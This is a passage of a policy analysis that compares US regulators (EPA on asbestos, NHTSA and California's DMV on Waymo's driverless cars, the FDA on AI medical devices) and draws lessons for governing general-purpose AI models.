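TSCA required EPA to protect people adequately "using the least burdensome requirements". It listed the available measures, from a complete ban through limits on quantity to warning labels. The court read this to mean that EPA had to start with the least burdensome measure, work out its costs and benefits, and move to a stricter one only if that measure would leave too much risk. EPA also needed "substantial evidence" for its conclusions, the same strict standard that Congress set for OSHA.

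EPA had compared only two situations, asbestos under the existing rules and no asbestos. It had considered labels and tighter workplace controls but had never calculated how many lives they would save, or at what cost. The five versions of a ban it studied differed only in their dates. EPA reasoned that no level of exposure was safe, so anything short of a ban would leave some risk, but the judges answered that Congress had not asked for zero risk.

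The judges also faulted EPA for counting the lives saved only up to 2000, although asbestos cancers can take decades to appear, and for treating any lives saved later as an extra, unquantified benefit. After the hearings closed, EPA had added new exposure estimates that manufacturers had no chance to question, and these raised the expected benefits by more than a third. It had also declined to weigh the dangers of the materials that would replace asbestos.

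The court left part of the rule in place. EPA could still ban new uses of asbestos and products that nobody was making when it issued the rule, and EPA has kept those bans.

### Why EPA stopped using the power

The Fifth Circuit refused to rehear the case, the government did not appeal to the Supreme Court, and EPA never reissued the ban. In 2005 GAO found that EPA had restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals under this part of TSCA, the last in 1990. About 62,000 chemicals were in commerce when EPA began its reviews in 1979. Officials told GAO that a rule's costs are easier to document than a chemical's risks, and that it was hard to prove any measure was the least burdensome.

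Rothschild disputes the usual conclusion that the statute made a ban impossible. She argues that EPA already had the information to show that the benefits exceeded the costs, but had resisted putting numbers on them. Donald Elliott, EPA's general counsel at the time, thought the judges would have been satisfied with some evidence that EPA had considered milder measures and rejected them for sensible reasons. But the staff were demoralized, and their political superiors did not want to try again. Companies were also switching to substitutes, and Linda Fisher, who led the toxics office, recalled that "people were getting out of asbestos faster than EPA could write a rule."

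Rothschild is convincing about asbestos because EPA had some of the best evidence it had ever seen linking exposure to cancer. Few chemicals have evidence that strong, so the officials who gave up on the power in general had a better case than those who gave up on the asbestos ban.

EPA had the expertise and a proven hazard, but it lost because its statute also required it to show that measures short of a ban would not be enough. An AI agency under a statute with the same wording would have to show that warnings, usage limits and monitoring could not make a model safe enough before it could order the developer to withdraw it. It would have to show this for a model that had been on sale for only a few months.

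EPA acted on far more new chemicals than existing ones under the same statute. A company must notify the agency and wait 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. According to GAO, those reviews had led to some action on more than 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals by 2005, including over 1,600 that companies withdrew. EPA acted only five times against chemicals already on the market, where it had to prove its case. The reviews of new chemicals were often thin, however, because companies did not have to test a chemical before giving notice.

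### A new test and a second ban

Congress amended TSCA on June 22, 2016, removing the "least burdensome" requirement. EPA now decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering cost, and it must regulate any that do. It considers cost only when choosing how to regulate. To win Republican votes, Democrats accepted wider preemption of state chemical laws, which numbered more than 1,100 by the 2010s. In its March 2026 recommendations on AI, the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws but did not ask it to give any federal regulator new power comparable to what EPA gained.

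EPA included asbestos in the first ten chemicals it would evaluate under the amended act. Roll Call's *EPA finalizes ban on all remaining uses and importation of asbestos* (2024) describes the resulting rule as the first under the new process. The rule covers chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that companies were still known to import. It bans chrysotile in the diaphragms used to make chlorine, replacement brakes and several kinds of gasket, with phase-out periods ranging from months to years.

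| | 1989 ban | 2024 chrysotile rule |
|---|---|---|
| First public step | October 1979 | December 2016 |
| Proposal | January 1986 | April 2022 |
| Final rule | July 1989 | March 2024 |
| Months from first step to final rule | 117 | 87 |
| Months from proposal to final rule | 41 | 24 |
| Status in December 2026 | Mostly overturned in 1991 | In force |

The second rule was also at risk. In June 2025, EPA asked the Fifth Circuit to keep the lawsuits on hold while it reassessed the rule (Environmental Law Institute, *TSCA Section 6 Risk Management Rule (RMR) Litigation*, 2025). EPA dropped that plan a month later. The US Chamber of Commerce then urged the court to strike down the rule, arguing that EPA had failed to consult other regulators as the law required (Curley, *Chamber Tells 5th Circ. EPA Asbestos Ban Goes Too Far*, 2026). By May 2026, the chemical industry had dropped one of its three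 claims because the affected companies were already complying with the requirement it challenged (Bloomberg Law, *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit*, 2026).

In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the asbestos rule on November 19, 2026. It held that none of the challengers had standing, because none had properly shown that the rule injured it. The court did not consider whether the ban was lawful. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, explains that the chemical associations had devoted a single sentence to standing and had not shown which companies were their members. The unions and health groups that wanted a stricter rule also failed to establish standing.

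Another case suggests what might have happened to the asbestos ban if its opponents had not made a procedural mistake. On September 15, 2026, the same court struck down EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) reports that the rule had prohibited 40 of the chemical's 53 uses. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the judges found errors of law and a lack of substantial evidence. So courts can still overturn EPA's rules despite the better test in the statute, and ten years after the amendment, the asbestos ban is in force partly because of that procedural mistake.

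### Old statutes and new models

EPA had a statute about chemicals, whereas agencies that want to regulate AI mostly have to extend older laws to cover it. Two recent Supreme Court decisions have made that riskier.

In 2015, EPA used a rarely invoked part of the Clean Air Act to push power companies from coal toward gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency in *West Virginia v. EPA* on June 30, 2022. It held that in "extraordinary cases" of great economic and political significance, an agency must point to clear authorization from Congress, a rule known as the major questions doctrine. The majority was suspicious because EPA had found a sweeping new power in an old provision, and because Congress had repeatedly declined to adopt a similar program. An agency that used an old statute to license general-purpose AI models would invite the same suspicion, since Congress has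 debated AI legislation for years without creating a licensing system.

The FDA had a similar experience with tobacco. In 1996 it claimed authority over cigarettes by treating nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering it. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000, and Congress did not give the agency power over tobacco until 2009.

The second decision, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* of June 28, 2024, also applies to ordinary cases. Since 1984, under *Chevron* deference, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide the best reading for themselves, though the agency's view may persuade them and Congress can still expressly leave a matter to the agency's discretion. Even old rules are vulnerable. *How a refinery fire ended a 25-year-old national mental health rule* (Guillén, 2026) describes how Exxon Mobil's challenge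 to a $691 fine ended the rule. The court said the end of *Chevron* may have been decisive.

*Loper Bright* also makes it harder for agencies to adapt. Under *Chevron*, an agency could have read a statute one way for the chatbots of 2023 and another way for the agents of 2026, as long as both readings were reasonable. The Court now holds that a statute's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts it.

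Judges have already begun deciding for themselves how old laws apply to AI. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that the Copyright Act of 1976 requires a human author, so nobody could register an image whose only listed author was an AI system. The Copyright Office had taken the same position, but the court reached it through its own reading of the act.

An agency's legal authority is most secure when it applies its statute to a deployer in its own field. If the FDA went beyond medical software and claimed authority over the underlying general-purpose model, the developer could reply that the legal definition of a device depends on intended use, and that it sells a general tool. An agency's authority under an old statute is likely to weaken as it moves from regulating deployers toward regulating developers.

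One attempt to regulate AI developers directly ended before it reached a court. In a 2023 order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950, a law for securing military supplies, to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024, but President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

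The two decisions also limit officials who want less regulation. Executive Order 14365 told the FCC to consider adopting a federal disclosure standard for AI. If the FCC adopts one and uses it to override state AI laws, it will probably have to find the authority in the Communications Act of 1934. The states could then argue that Congress never clearly gave the FCC power over AI models.

### The case for strict review

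Some scholars think the 1991 judges did their job well. Stephen Breyer, who later joined the Supreme Court, cited the asbestos ban in 1993 as a great effort that would save very few lives at high cost. Cass Sunstein, Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner have also defended the ruling. EPA's own figures support this view. The agency expected the ban on asbestos pipe to save about three lives over thirteen years, at $43 million to $76 million each, and the ban on roof shingles to save a third of a life for a total of at least $23 million.

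A ban can also do harm. Water companies would have replaced asbestos pipe largely with PVC, and EPA acknowledged that making PVC might carry a similar cancer risk. A study EPA had commissioned also raised doubts about whether asbestos-free brakes would stop older cars as well. These risks don't settle whether the ban was justified, since EPA's low count of lives saved came partly from its decision to stop counting in 2000, and drivers in Europe were already using the substitute brakes. But the judges were right that EPA should have compared the risks of the substitutes with those of asbestos.

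The same question arises when a regulator restricts an AI model. If users move to an open-weight model whose safeguards anyone can remove, the restriction could increase the danger. It would be useful for a court to make the agency study this first, but the original model would stay on sale during the study.

Strict review would do less harm if courts threw out only the parts of a rule that failed. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths that EPA expected to prevent. The court called EPA's work on these products its most impressive, and said the ban on asbestos in the brakes of new vehicles appeared reasonable. It still struck down that ban along with the bans on shingles and pipe, because EPA had skipped the same step for all of them.

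## Automated vehicles: rules, recalls and crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, regulates car safety in the United States. AI that drives a car falls within the agency's field, and NHTSA has much clearer authority over the company that makes it than it would have over the maker of a chatbot.

NHTSA writes Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set minimum requirements for parts such as brake hoses, seat belts, airbags and mirrors. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet these standards, and NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale. Afterwards, the agency tests some vehicles, collects complaints and investigates. If a vehicle breaks a standard, or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, the manufacturer must recall it and repair it free of charge. A vehicle can be defective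 without breaking any standard, so NHTSA can act against driving software even if no standard covers it.

### The rear-view camera

In 2002 Greg Gulbransen was backing his SUV down his driveway when he hit and killed his two-year-old son Cameron, who was too small to see in any mirror. NHTSA later estimated that reversing cars and light trucks killed about 210 people a year, 39% of them children under five. In 2008 Congress passed a law named after Cameron that ordered the agency to expand drivers' view behind their vehicles. NHTSA's final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014), gives most of the dates below. The others come from *Eliminating cars' blind spots to save lives* by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that sued over the rule's delay, and from Center for Effective Government's *White House Finalizes Long-Overdue Rule to Prevent Kids from Being Hurt*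 (2014).

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Congress orders the rule | February 28, 2008 |
| First public notice | March 2009 |
| Proposal | December 7, 2010 |
| Congress's deadline for the final rule | February 28, 2011 |
| Draft final rule goes to the White House | November 2011 |
| NHTSA withdraws the draft | June 2013 |
| Safety groups and two parents sue | September 25, 2013 |
| Final rule published | April 7, 2014 |
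| All new light vehicles must comply | May 1, 2018 |

The rule took 61 months from the first public notice, including 40 after the proposal, close to OSHA's average of 39 for that stage. The deadline had little effect because the statute let the Transportation Secretary set a new one by notifying Congress and giving reasons. The Secretary did so four times, and the last extension ran to January 2015.

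The White House kept the draft for 19 months, past its 120-day limit. NHTSA then withdrew the draft for more study and looked for crashes involving cars that already had cameras, but found only two. Nothing it learned after the proposal changed its general approach, although it relaxed several technical requirements. It issued the rule on March 31, 2014, one day before a federal appeals court was due to hear the lawsuit.

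Public Citizen cites the department's estimate that the delay past Congress's deadline allowed 237 to 280 preventable deaths. The estimates in the final rule suggest a much lower toll. By 2014 carmakers were adding cameras on their own, and NHTSA expected 73% of new vehicles to have them by 2018. It therefore credited the rule with saving only 13 to 15 lives a year, compared with 58 to 69 for cameras on every vehicle. NHTSA expected the rule to cost at least $546 million a year, more than the benefits it could put in dollars.

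NHTSA acknowledged that the law and the long rulemaking may have pushed carmakers to act early. A slow rule can do some good before companies have to comply, as long as they can see what it will require. Carmakers could see this from 2010, when the proposal specified the ten-by-twenty-foot area that drivers would have to be able to see.

Most of NHTSA's mandated rules have been late. GAO's *Traffic Safety* (2022) examined 22 rules that Congress ordered in 2012 and 2015. By April 2022 NHTSA had finished six, all after their deadlines. Officials and outside experts blamed changing priorities, complicated subjects and a lack of resources. GAO also found that NHTSA scheduled the review of drafts but not the research and writing that come before it. NHTSA agreed in 2022 to fix this, as GAO recommended, but GAO's latest update still lists the recommendation as open.

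The agency then sped up. According to NHTSA's *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024), it issued 37 final rules in three years, partly because of extra money from a 2021 law, and had completed 38 of 57 mandated rules by December 2024. The report's list includes more mandates from the 2012 and 2015 laws than GAO's, so the two totals are not comparable. NHTSA had finished only four of the eleven rules that the 2021 law required. The faster pace may not last. NHTSA's staff fell from 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026).

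### Cars without drivers or steering wheels

Many federal standards assume that a person is driving. A company can still let software drive an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals, because the car meets the standards. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, built its fleet this way. A car without manual controls needs either new wording in the standards or an exemption.

The main finished rule on automated vehicles dates from 2022 and adapts occupant protection standards to vehicles without traditional controls (GAO, *Department of Transportation, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, 2022). In April 2025, NHTSA opened an exemption program to vehicles built in the United States, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework*. That September, NHTSA announced plans for three more rules, on gear shifts, windshield wiping and defrosting, and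 lights.

These measures remove obstacles to selling driverless cars, but none of them tests how well the software drives. Writing such a test would be hard because the law requires each standard to be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms. An engineer can measure stopping distance the same way every time, but it is much less clear how to measure whether a car behaves sensibly around a road crew.

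### Crash reports by order

NHTSA has tools that work faster than rulemaking. In June 2021 it issued a Standing General Order requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person watches the road. The agency used its power to demand information for investigations, so it did not have to go through notice and comment.

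A company must report a crash if its system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies originally had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to a hospital or involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. A 2025 amendment extended the deadline to five days (Sidley, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*). Companies report less serious crashes of fully automated cars once a month, and the amendment also let them skip the monthly report if they had nothing to disclose (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025).

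NHTSA amended its crash-reporting order three times in four years, which would have been almost impossible with a rule. It can weaken or drop the order just as quickly. The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA planned to propose a permanent rule to replace it, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*. In a May 2026 notice, NHTSA still described the reporting duties as current and called the reports a primary source of information about possible defects.

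In 2024 NHTSA enforced the order by fining Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, $1.5 million because its first reports on a 2023 crash left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian. But the order covers only crashes, so it does not require a company to report a driverless car that speeds past a road crew without touching anyone.

### Recalls by software update

In a traditional recall, owners have to take their cars to a dealer, and many never do. Waymo owns its robotaxis and can update them remotely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the agency, gives an unusually exact record of how a recall by remote update works.

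On April 11 and 19, 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo's safety committee met on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until it had made some fixes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on June 8 to issue a recall. It started updating the software on June 16 and resumed freeway trips on June 25. By June 29 all 3,871 cars had the fix, 42 days after the Bay Area incidents.

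The report lists no federal standard that the cars violated. Waymo recalled them for a defect under a 1966 law, and NHTSA did not have to write new rules.

But by October, Waymo's cars were entering closed freeway lanes again despite the fix. An earlier recall had a similar problem. In December 2025 Waymo reported that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)). All the affected cars already had updated software by then. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened afterwards, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

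A software recall is therefore quick to carry out but hard to verify. A mechanic can see whether a new brake hose is in place, but finding out whether new driving software has solved a problem takes months of watching the cars. NHTSA also struggles to keep its own investigations on schedule. *Feds Fault NHTSA On Failure To Meet Deadlines For Safety Investigations* (Webb, 2023) describes a government audit that found the agency missed internal deadlines or departed from its procedures more than 90% of the time.

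### California bars Waymo from its freeways

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo's filings list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9.

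On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It found that they posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working, Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported when the order became public.

| Action | Who had the power | Date | Days after the Route 101 incident |
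|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway ban in California | California DMV | November 11 | 6 |
| Freeway pause in all other markets | Waymo | Announced November 17 | 12 |
| Two recalls filed | Waymo, under NHTSA's recall rules | November 19 | 14 |
| Permanent fix for closed lanes | Waymo | Not ready by November 30 | More than 25 |

In November 2026 the DMV could act in six days because Waymo needs a DMV permit to operate, and the DMV only had to add a restriction to it. The permit sets out where and in what conditions the cars may drive. The DMV had widened those limits on November 21, 2025, and Waymo then had to ask a second state regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

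The permit also put the burden of proof on the company. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must show its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to the freeways. In the asbestos case, EPA had to prove that no measure short of a ban would be enough. The DMV, by contrast, could impose a partial restriction immediately, and the cars continued to carry passengers on city streets.

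Six days is a fair measure of how fast the DMV can act, but it makes the system as a whole look faster than it was. The DMV told KQED that the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions that followed incidents on May 18 (KQED's *Hazard to Public Safety*). Counted from May 18, the ban took almost six months, during which the state let Waymo return to the freeways with a repair that turned out to be inadequate.

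The DMV has authority only within California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where Waymo had allowed freeway driving: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo stopped voluntarily in the last three. Other regulators might have forced it to stop later, but none had to.

Both federal recalls cover Waymo's whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and its remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns intersections where police direct traffic. It came after a collision in which a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished the update for this second problem on November 6, thirteen days before it filed the recall. That recall created a public record of the repair and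 gave NHTSA something to check later, but it did not cause the repair.

Waymo says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Even if these figures are right, they don't conflict with the DMV's finding, because they count only crashes and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents. A car can be safer per mile than a human driver on average and still have a recurring fault that endangers road workers.

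Because of the ban, some passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway will ride with a human driver instead. If Waymo's comparison also holds on freeways, some of them will be at greater risk. The DMV's finding concerned only the hazard in construction zones. A regulator that can act within days will often act before anyone has worked out the effects of the alternative, so it helps if the restriction is narrow and easy to reverse.

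A California state agency acted fastest in this case. The White House wants to ban states from regulating AI development. California's power over driverless taxi permits could survive that ban because the permits concern the use of AI, but a broader law could take it away.

### What a general-purpose model lacks

Developers of general-purpose models do not need a permit like Waymo's from a US sector regulator, so an agency has no permit to which it can add restrictions. To limit a model's use, it would have to prove that the model breaks an existing law or write a new rule. A permit for deployers would be easier to create, since states already license hospitals and insurers. A state could forbid a hospital to use a model for dosing, but it would have to do the same for every other hospital using that model, and the developer could still sell it elsewhere.

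Waymo was also easy to identify. It writes the driving software, owns the cars and runs the taxi service, so the DMV had one company to deal with, and that company could stop every car. A developer that runs a model on its own servers could likewise change or withdraw it within hours, but it doesn't control the hospital's instructions to the model or what the staff do with the answers. Nobody has Waymo's kind of control over an open-weight model.

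The DMV could also treat freeways and city streets separately. A car's software can detect which kind of road it is on, and an outsider can check. The uses of a general-purpose model are not as clearly separated. A developer can instruct its model to refuse questions about drug doses, but a user can present the same question as homework, fiction or a spreadsheet problem.

The most important difference between automated vehicles and general-purpose AI may be how people learn that something has gone wrong. Waymo's safety committee met the day after the cars drove into the construction zones, because the company can see what its cars do. A chatbot developer can see the conversation but usually can't see whether a patient then took the wrong dose. NHTSA could order crash reports in 2021 because its statute already gave it the power to demand information from vehicle companies, and because a crash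 is easy to recognize. An agency that wanted similar reports for general-purpose AI would need similar power over developers. It would also have to define which events to report and get some of the information from deployers, who are often the only ones who see the harm.

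## AI medical devices: approving changes in advance

Companies need the FDA's permission to sell many medical devices, and they have to supply the evidence. The FDA therefore has the same advantage over them that California's DMV had over Waymo. It has also adapted its review to AI by letting a company get future software changes approved along with the software itself.

### One review for a product that keeps changing

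Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, unless it is a kind that Congress has excluded. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk and exempts many of the least risky from review, as *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* explains. Most other devices go through 510(k) review, in which the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence. Of the 1,247 devices on an earlier version of the FDA's list of AI devices, 96% had come through 510(k), according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*.

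Under an agreement with the industry, whose fees help pay for reviews, the FDA aims to decide 95% of 510(k) applications within 90 days and 70% of De Novo requests within 150. These targets exclude the time a company spends answering the agency's questions, so the total wait is often longer.

This process works best for products that stay the same. A company must file a new 510(k) application if it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining an AI model can alter its answer on any scan, so many updates would need a new application. A company that wanted to improve its model every three months could spend most of the year waiting for clearance.

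According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, companies have generally sold "locked" software, which does not change after the FDA authorizes it. But a locked model can still become less accurate when a hospital buys new scanners or starts treating different patients, because the hospital's images may no longer resemble the ones the company used for training.

### What the company promises

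In a predetermined change control plan, a company describes the changes it expects to make to a device and asks the FDA to authorize them together with the device itself. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts.

The company first lists the specific changes and states how the device should perform after each one. A general promise to improve the model is not enough. It then writes a protocol that explains where new data will come from and how staff will retrain the model, test it and deliver the update to users. The company has to set the passing score in advance and test on data not used for training. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests would catch the risks.

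The FDA reviews all of this before the device goes on sale. After that, the company checks each update itself. If the plan lists the change and the company has followed the protocol, the company records the update in its quality files and releases it without a new application. If the retrained model misses the passing score, or the company wants a change the plan doesn't list, the company will probably have to apply again. A plan does not allow new medical uses or unrestricted replacement of the model, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* emphasizes.

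The guidance isn't legally binding, but a company must follow its own plan once it is authorized. If the company departs from the plan, its device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded," and the FDA can seek a court order to seize the product or stop the sales. Congress also limited how far a series of updates can weaken the standard competitors must meet. A company that claims equivalence to a device with a plan must compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, before any of the planned changes.

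### Five and a half years to final guidance

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| FDA discussion paper proposes the plans | April 2019 |
| FDA authorizes the first plans, case by case | 2020 |
| FDA action plan | January 12, 2021 |
| Congress authorizes the plans by statute | December 29, 2022 |
| Draft guidance | April 3, 2023 |
| Final guidance | December 4, 2024 |
| FDA reissues the guidance | August 18, 2025 |

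Most of these dates come from the history in the FDA's 2024 guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives the date of the first plans, and Yoo's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) gives the date of the reissue. The current version of the guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts.

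The FDA took 68 months from the discussion paper to final guidance, including 20 months from draft to final. The whole process was slow for guidance and took seven months longer than NHTSA's rear-view camera rule.

But the delay did less damage than the slow OSHA and NHTSA rules, because the FDA didn't have to wait for its own guidance. It could judge a plan whenever a company submitted one, and it authorized the first within about 20 months of the discussion paper. An agency that reviews products one at a time can try out a policy on a few before writing it down. The statute then gave the plans a firm legal basis, which became more valuable after *Loper Bright*.

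### Fibresolve, version 1 and version 2

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria of Berkeley, California, is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. It analyzes a CT scan, a three-dimensional X-ray image, and returns either "suggestive of IPF" or "inconclusive".

Imvaria applied through the De Novo route on June 29, 2022, and the FDA granted the request more than 18 months later, on January 12, 2024, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN220040*. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* reports a test on 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Fibresolve flagged 41% of those 83 and left 87% of the other patients unflagged. Five experts who saw the scans and medical charts, but no biopsy results, flagged 13% of the patients with the disease and left 96% of the others unflagged.

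The FDA objected that both of Imvaria's comparisons favored the device. Imvaria had compared the software's detection rate with that of the cautious experts, but had compared its false alarms with a fixed limit that was easier to meet. The FDA also noted that the scans dated from 2005 to 2018 and might not represent modern equipment. Doctors had revised their diagnostic guidelines in 2022, so experts today would probably flag more patients than the panel did. The agency found only a "small probable benefit" and ordered Imvaria to study the software on modern scans after it went on sale.

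Imvaria then submitted a change control plan, which the FDA received on June 30, 2025, and cleared 130 days later, on November 7 (FDA 2025). The plan allows Imvaria to change the model's architecture, train it on new data and add inputs besides the scan. Each new version has to pass the same kind of statistical tests as the original and perform about as well as the version before it.

Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues published the results for version 2 on July 30, 2026, in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. One of them is Imvaria's chief executive. The paper attributes the plan to the original De Novo decision, but the FDA's database lists it with the 2025 clearance. Version 2 combines the old model with a new one that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung capacity measurement is missing, the software uses version 1.

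| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease flagged, all 300 cases | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Patients without it left unflagged, all 300 cases | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Patients with the disease flagged, 137 thin-slice scans | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Patients without it left unflagged, 137 thin-slice scans | 82.5% | 84.5% |

Doctors are supposed to use the thin-slice scans with Fibresolve. Across all 300 cases, version 2 flagged three more patients with the disease and raised three fewer false alarms, differences too small to distinguish from chance. The plan required only that version 2 be less than ten percentage points worse than version 1, and the worst plausible result was a drop of 1.2 points in detection.

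The plan let Imvaria update its software without another review like the one that had taken 130 days. The new version still has the weakness that worried the FDA, because Imvaria tested it on the same 300 patients, using the same set of old scans. The ten-point margin is also wide for software that detects 41% of cases. A slightly worse version could pass, and several in a row could add up to a real decline. The plan limits this decline by requiring every version to detect clearly more than 30% of cases and leave clearly more than 80% of other patients unflagged.

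### After the sale

The FDA's list of authorized AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update on September 4, 2026, the latest authorized on June 29, according to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor. About three-quarters of the devices authorized by the end of 2025 were for radiology. The list is incomplete because the FDA finds the devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms.

None of the 1,614 devices uses a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, or any other generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. A government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized a generative AI device. The FDA has given "breakthrough" status to a few generative AI devices, including tools that draft radiology reports, but that status only gives companies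 closer contact with the agency and faster review.

Staff cuts at the FDA have not visibly reduced the number of authorizations. In February 2025 the agency dismissed many recently hired device staff, then called some of them back within days. The following month, the Department of Health and Human Services announced that the FDA would lose about 3,500 jobs, though it promised to spare reviewers. IntuitionLabs counted 295 AI devices authorized in 2025, and FDA Law Blog counted 253 in 2024. These totals don't measure how carefully the remaining staff examined each application.

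The public record often doesn't show how well companies tested their devices. An audit of 691 devices, which IntuitionLabs summarizes, found incomplete reporting of study design, sample size, randomized trials and patient outcomes. Fibresolve's summary is unusually informative, but the evidence it describes was weak.

Monitoring after sale is even weaker. The FDA's adverse event database records specific incidents, and a gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as one, according to *AEGIS*. Such a decline is much harder to notice than a car crash. If software that used to find eight tumors in ten now finds seven, each missed tumor looks like an ordinary mistake. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working but this is "not always happening."

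In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The agency said the request did not communicate new guidance or expectations.

### A chatbot that gives medical advice

Suppose two companies build products on the same general-purpose model. One sells an app for diagnosing rashes from photos, and the other sells a general assistant to which users also upload photos of their rashes. The app is a medical device, so it needs the FDA's permission. The assistant may not be one, even if it gives the same answers to many more people, because the legal definition of a medical device depends on intended use.

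Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device makers, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools in medicine are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space." Many companies are limiting these tools to administrative work until the FDA clarifies its requirements. In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that gives users personal wellness advice. The company said the feature did not need FDA review.

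The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts, discussed generative AI devices in November 2024 and AI for mental health in November 2025. At the second meeting, experts asked for a clearer line between medical devices and wellness products, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI*. William Agnew, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. Nearly a quarter of people who use large language models have used one for mental health, according to a study in *JMIR Mental Health*.

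But the FDA has since loosened some limits on what counts as a wellness product. It has also started a pilot program, TEMPO, in which companies can collect data from patients without first getting permission to sell their products. One participant, Limbic, provides therapy by phone with an AI voice. The pilot could produce evidence on real use that the FDA lacks, but patients will use the products before the agency has reviewed them.

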